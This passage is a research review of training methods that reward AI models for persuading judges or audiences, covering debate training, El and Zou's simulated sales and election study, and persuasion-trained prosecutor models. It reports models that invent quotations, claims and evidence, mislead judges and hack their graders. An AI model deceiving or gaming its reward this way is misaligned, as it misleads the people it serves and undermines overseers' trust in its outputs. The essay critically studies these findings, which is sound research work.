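The solver can learn from a judge that makes mistakes, as long as correct solutions earn more on average than wrong ones. The July experiment subtracted a group mean from each reward, as GRPO does, so any penalty that fell equally on all solutions to a problem cancelled out. The table gives made-up acceptance rates for a solver that is right 80% of the time.

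| Judge's behaviour | Accepts right solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Extra reward for being right | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic turns harsh | 90% | 40% | 0.5 | 84% |
| After the critic turns harsh | 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 42% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 20% |

In the second row, the judge is wrong more than half the time, but a right solution still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one, so the solver can keep learning. In the last row, the solver learns nothing. A critic that wins almost every debate, as DeepMind's did without a cap, moves the game closer to the case in the last row. Any small remaining differences in reward may then reflect style or chance, and training on them could lower accuracy.

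The judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the solver is learning. The difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions is more useful, but a developer can't measure either one on tasks without an answer key.

### Does the critic have to learn?

A critic that never trains can't learn to manipulate the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested in 2026 whether such a critic would be good enough. Its researchers imitated training by selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every pair. If $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$, perfect selection on both sides gives

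$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c),$$

the score of the solution that best survives its most damaging critique. The researchers applied less pressure than this, for instance by taking the best of 10 samples, and could vary the pressure on each side separately.

With no critic, picking the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on a set of visual puzzles. Adding a critic made the drop in accuracy on programming problems smaller. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. Letting the solver reply helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with formal mathematical proofs.

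In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train along with the solver. The results may differ because training can teach the solver a trick that defeats the same frozen critic on every problem, while selection works on one question at a time and only from what the model already writes. Arcadia Alignment lists this difference among the limits of its method. It also used just 28 questions in its main tests and turned off the debaters' reasoning, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

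How much an untrained critic helps also depends on the models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), and added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). Their critic could agree with the solution, and no model was trained or rewarded. The scores below give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and a perfect judge would score 1.

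| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and solver's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Programming | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Programming | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B | Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
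| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues mainly compare debate with the solver defending its own solution. In mathematics that is an easy baseline to beat, because all three judges did worse with the defence than with the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate clearly helped only in the first four rows.

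In their first five tests, on programming and logic, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Judges that did not benefit tended to summarise the critique without checking it. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added nothing, as Arnesen and colleagues also found.

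Even a judge that benefits from a critic may rely on it heavily. For the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop may occur because the problems critics get wrong are also harder for the judge. But a judge that follows its critic this closely would be easy to mislead if the critic's reward depended on the verdict. A commenter on the researchers' post objected that a critic with no stake in the outcome is closer to a grading aid than to debate, and the researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial.

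### A debate in which little was learned

Critics can also miss a well-hidden flaw. In the prime-counting example, the opponent could always find the half with the wrong count. A dishonest debater might instead split a false claim into parts so complicated that nobody can tell which one is false, a problem known as obfuscated arguments.

Prover-estimator debate is a 2025 design meant to prevent this. One player, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which of them is false. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it thinks is furthest off, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough to check. If the estimator gives probability $p$ to a claim with truth value $y$ (1 if true, 0 if false), its penalty is $(y-p)^2$. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 per claim,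 so the estimator has to learn something about the claims to do better.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play both roles, using questions about long passages. A larger model checked the final claims. They say the players exploited the estimator or settled into uninformative play, which they attribute to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how such models learn.

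Their measurements suggest a simpler failure, in which the players hardly learned at all. The 1-billion-parameter prover barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward was usually negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim it was supposed to divide. The prover also received only one update every five rounds, or about 20 in a 100-round run.

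Guan and Hou say that the failure wasn't due only to scale, but they also list small models, limited hardware, shallow debates and unreliable checking among the likely causes. They did not measure obfuscation. The experiment shows that models may not learn to play even a well-designed game, but it can't show what competent players would do.

### Deploying only the solver's answer

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's behaviour is acceptable because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues one side regardless of the facts, and they accept that it may lie. On this view, the critic's advantage even makes training safer, since a solution has to be very convincing to survive. The July experiment partly supports them, because the solutions kept improving while the critic misled the judge.

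This defence is strongest where the right answers are known, because a developer can check that the solver is still improving. Debate is meant for tasks where nobody knows the answers, so a developer would have trouble telling a critic that only makes the judge stricter from one that has made the verdicts meaningless.

The model also keeps what it learned from writing the critic's text, even if that text is discarded. In DeepMind's experiments, the same network solved the problems and learned to exaggerate and, with the weakened judge, to invent quotations. Kenton and colleagues measured its accuracy in mathematics and left the effects of debate on deception to later work. Training separate networks as solver and critic would avoid this but would need twice as much memory.

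The word limit also has a drawback, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and if the judge doesn't understand the objection, training rewards the flawed solution. In DeepMind's runs, limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, so the cap may have done little harm on competition problems within that range. This is weak evidence about long programs or research reports, where explaining an error may take several pages of context.

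An alternative to limiting the critic's words is to reward it for honesty. Kenton and colleagues tried a version of this: they froze the solver and used the true answers to reward the critic whenever the judge reached the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could therefore learn to recognise many errors but had trouble getting this judge to accept the truth, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts also requires an answer key, so developers could not use this method directly on the tasks for which they most need debate.

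## Simulated sales, elections and social media: rewarding the message the audience prefers

Unlike the judge in debate training, who tries to decide which answer is right, shoppers, voters and social media users pick the message they like and often can't check whether it is true. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on simulated choices of this kind. They found that the models won over more of their audience but also made more deceptive claims, and they attribute this to competition.

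### Two messages and twenty simulated readers

El and Zou had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

For each of these sources, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The other message is discarded. A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the readers' comments. If $a$ is the source, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the messages, $m_y$ is the winner and $t_i$ is the comment of reader $i$, training minimises

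$$-\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2).$$

Text feedback uses $\lambda = 1$; setting $\lambda = 0$ gives rejection fine-tuning. Simulated readers then compared each trained model's messages with those of its untrained version, using 1,024 new sources per task.

| Model and method | Sales win rate | Elections win rate | Social media win rate |
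|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |

To measure harm, GPT-4o answered a yes-or-no question, called a probe, about each message. The table gives the share of messages it flagged.

| Probe | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
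|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
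| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harmful behaviour rose in nine of the ten pairs of model and probe, whichever training method El and Zou used. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell.

The probes are narrower than their names suggest. The disinformation probe checks only whether a message contains numbers that are not in the source, so it would flag a true statistic the model added and miss an invented quotation. In one of El and Zou's examples, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The populism probe looks for phrases such as "take back", which are not necessarily deceptive. People who labelled 100 of the messages agreed with the probes on 88 of them.

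### Checking the headline figures

In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

The election figures come from different models as well as different methods. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. With text feedback, Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%. Only the social media figures (7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation) come from a single model and method. The version El and Zou presented at ICML, a machine learning conference,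 in 2026 pairs the figures the same way.

Correcting the pairs doesn't reverse the result, but the percentages for gains and harms are hard to compare. The gains are percentage points above an even split, and each simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise. The harms are relative increases from low starting rates. The 188.6% rise is from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024, and Llama's 14.0% rise is from about 23 to 27 pitches. If each message is treated as an independent sample, only Qwen's two increases in posts are clearly larger than chance would often produce. The agreement across nine pairs is better evidence than most of the individual increases.

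El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The average gains in sales and elections were larger than with the first audience, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations of model, method and probe, down from 18. Misrepresentation and populism again rose in every case. On average, unsafe encouragement fell slightly and disinformation in campaign statements did not change.

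The flagged messages also can't account for most of the models' success. With text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of its sales comparisons, but the probe flagged only 2.6% of its pitches. Even if those pitches had won every comparison instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 of the 5.9 points above 50%.

The same applies to El and Zou's test with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The test used 49 pairs of pitches, of which only one or two would be expected to contain a flagged claim. It is therefore good evidence that the training made pitches more appealing, but little evidence about whether people reward deception. The reported significance is also somewhat overstated, because the calculation treats the 925 choices as independent although 38 people made them.

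### Competition or approval?

The rival message in training was another sample from the same model, and El and Zou did not train a control model with each message scored for persuasiveness on its own. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effects of competition from those of seeking approval.

A short calculation shows how little competition there was. Let $\pi_0(m)$ be the untrained model's probability of writing message $m$, and $w(m)$ the share of comparisons that $m$ wins against that model's messages. When the model writes two messages and keeps the winner, the share of $m$ among the kept messages is

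$$q(m) = 2\,\pi_0(m)\,w(m),$$

where the 2 reflects that $m$ could be either sample. Now suppose someone scored each message alone by its $w(m)$ and kept it with that probability. The kept messages would have exactly the same mixture. Because the rival never learns, $w(m)$ is a fixed score for approval, and rejection fine-tuning on the winners is equivalent to training on that score.

The formula also limits how much selection can increase the share of posts with invented numbers. If 2% of posts contain an invented number and these posts beat others 60% of the time, they make up 2.4% of the training data. Even if they always won, their share could not more than double. For Qwen's posts, that would be a rise from 1.66% to about 3.3%, but the trained models reached 4.0% and 4.8%. Chance may explain some of the difference. Fine-tuning may also have had effects unrelated to selection, or trained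 Qwen to write more vivid detail, which led it to invent more numbers.

A better experiment would start several copies of one model from the same sources and give them equal amounts of training data:

- One copy would learn from a message picked at random from each pair, which would show what fine-tuning does by itself.
- Another would learn from messages that readers had rated one at a time.
- A third would learn from readers' choices between its messages and those of a rival that was also learning.

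Researchers could then compare how much the two copies deceive when they are equally persuasive. If the copy trained on separate ratings deceived as much as the copy trained against a learning rival, competition would not be needed to explain the harm.

### Persuasion without a rival

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to the missing control. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. There was no defence lawyer or rival prosecutor.

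With a sceptical juror, who began at a 10% probability of conviction, 100 steps of training raised the average change in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims in two tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

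An absolute reward for persuasion can therefore produce deception without a competitor. Wei and colleagues used GRPO, which compares each score with the group average but doesn't change the score. The size of the increase isn't comparable with El and Zou's, because the tasks, measures and amount of training differ.

The smaller model also used false information less often when it was trained against an easier audience. It did so in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, compared with nearly all trials after training against the sceptical one. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change their mind were among the tactics most closely associated with high final belief, but so were some honest ones, including logical argument.

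Some of the invented claims may not have been deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims they had invented were in the evidence. The models became worse at identifying these claims as invented as training went on, and made more errors when asked in the role of prosecutor.

### What a contest adds

Economists have compared relative and absolute rewards since Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, a paper published in a journal in 1981. In their model, each of two workers produces $q_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is skill, which costs the worker $C(\mu_i)$ to acquire, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. Whoever produces more receives $W_1$ and the other receives $W_2$. In equilibrium, each worker acquires skill until

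$$(W_1 - W_2)\,g(0) = C'(\mu),$$

where $g(0)$ is the probability density of an exact tie in luck. A worker paid $V$ per unit of output would stop at $C'(\mu) = V$. An employer who sets the prize gap at $V/g(0)$ therefore gets the same result as one who pays by the unit, provided that workers don't mind risk.

Likewise, if inventing a detail is an easy way to make a message more appealing, both a contest between messages and a separate score for appeal will reward it. The contest rewards it most when the messages are otherwise nearly equal. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) explains that incentives in such contests come from near ties, where a small improvement can change the ranking.

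The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model can't harm each other's output or choose how much risk to take, two options that make competition different.

Harming a rival increases a competitor's own reward only if rewards are relative. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, review many laboratory experiments and several studies of sport in which people sabotaged their rivals. They also cite a survey of Australian employees who helped colleagues less when their pay depended on relative performance, and describe how the National Cash Register Company sent salesmen in the 1890s to persuade shops to cancel orders placed with its rivals.

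El and Zou's set-up gave the models no opportunity for sabotage, since one message could not alter the other. Some campaign statements attacked "the radical progressive left", but this did not damage the competing statement, which was for the same candidate. The critic in debate training had a much clearer incentive for sabotage, because its reward rose whenever the judge rated the solution lower.

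Suppose a safe pitch always scores 5 for appeal, while a bold one scores 9 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 4.3. A seller paid by the score should choose the safe pitch, but in a contest for a single prize, the best choice depends on the number of rivals.

| Rivals, all with safe pitches | Chance of winning with a safe pitch | Chance of winning with the bold pitch |
|---|---|---|
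| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 33% |

El and Zou's experiment used only two messages at a time, so it would hardly show this effect. Evidence for it from experiments with people is mixed. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, paid people to make predictions and let them decide how much evidence to collect first. Competition was associated with more evidence gathering when people knew nothing about their peers, but less when they saw their peers' strategies and results.

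Competition seems to have a small average effect on people's moral behaviour in general. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 experiments, each designed by a different research team and each with a competitive group and a control group, with 18,123 participants in all. On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than one from the control group about 52% of the time. Results varied widely between designs, and in one, competition clearly improved behaviour. The result of a single experiment on language models could be similarly unrepresentative.

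### Models that compete and adapt

Few studies of language models vary competition by itself. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) does so with prompts that present a group discussion as a zero-sum contest. This framing made the models' behaviour more hostile and their work worse, while objective feedback from a judge reduced the problem. Competition can therefore affect models through prompts alone, but the experiment did not train them on a competitive reward.

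In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bid for a client's business, then reviewed the session and rewrote their own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after this revision, and it made more false claims. But the six models already made false claims in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions when they had no permission to deceive, and the study had no version without competition. Ying and colleagues call deception "evolutionarily stable", meaning that other strategies could not displace it, but they allowed only one revision, which is too few to test that.

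*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) provides a better test bed. Its sellers and buyers remember past rounds and can adapt, and sellers choose a product's real and advertised quality separately. Researchers can change the market's rules while keeping the rest fixed.

### Making deception cost more

Telling models to be honest is rarely enough. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that competing AI merchants invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings despite such an instruction. Their remedy uses customer complaints, because a marketplace usually can't check every claim. If $D$ is a seller's complaint rate and $r$ its reputation from 0 to 1, each round lowers the reputation by

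$$P = c\,(1 + \lambda r)\,\max(0,\, D - \tau).$$

The threshold $\tau$, about 7.5%, protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints, and $c$ sets the overall severity. With $\lambda$ at about 3.6, the same complaints make a seller with a perfect reputation lose 4.6 times as much as a seller with no reputation. This compensates for buyers checking trusted sellers less.

The merchants also received a reminder to reconsider their behaviour whenever their reputation fell. Together, the penalty and reminder sharply reduced the invention of features, which continued among merchants whose reputation was protected. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction. The merchants were competing for sales throughout, so competition does not have to lead to deception if deception loses customers. These were prompted models in a simulated market, and the penalty did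 not change their weights.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their prosecutor models on honest conversations before the persuasion training. This reduced bad tactics at first, but the models soon returned to them. Training the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at doing so but did not make them behave better.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each bad tactic worked better. Against the sceptical juror, three such tactics would cancel the largest possible reward for persuasion. The penalty reduced bad tactics by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger, but the models' persuasiveness rose by only 27% and 26%. When the models had first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's honest conversations, bad tactics fell by 72% and 60%, and persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%.

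The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. The same Qwen model played the juror, identified bad tactics for the penalty and measured the results, so some of the improvement may be judge hacking, in which the prosecutors learned to hide tactics from that model.

Training for success doesn't always make models lie more often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that training which favoured a company's interests did not significantly increase deception, while imitating the most honest of several answers reduced it. Training on answers graded for deception made lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent. The study covers only a few models and a modest number of conversations, but this last result shows a gap in probes like El and Zou's, which count deceptive messages without measuring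 how many people believe them.
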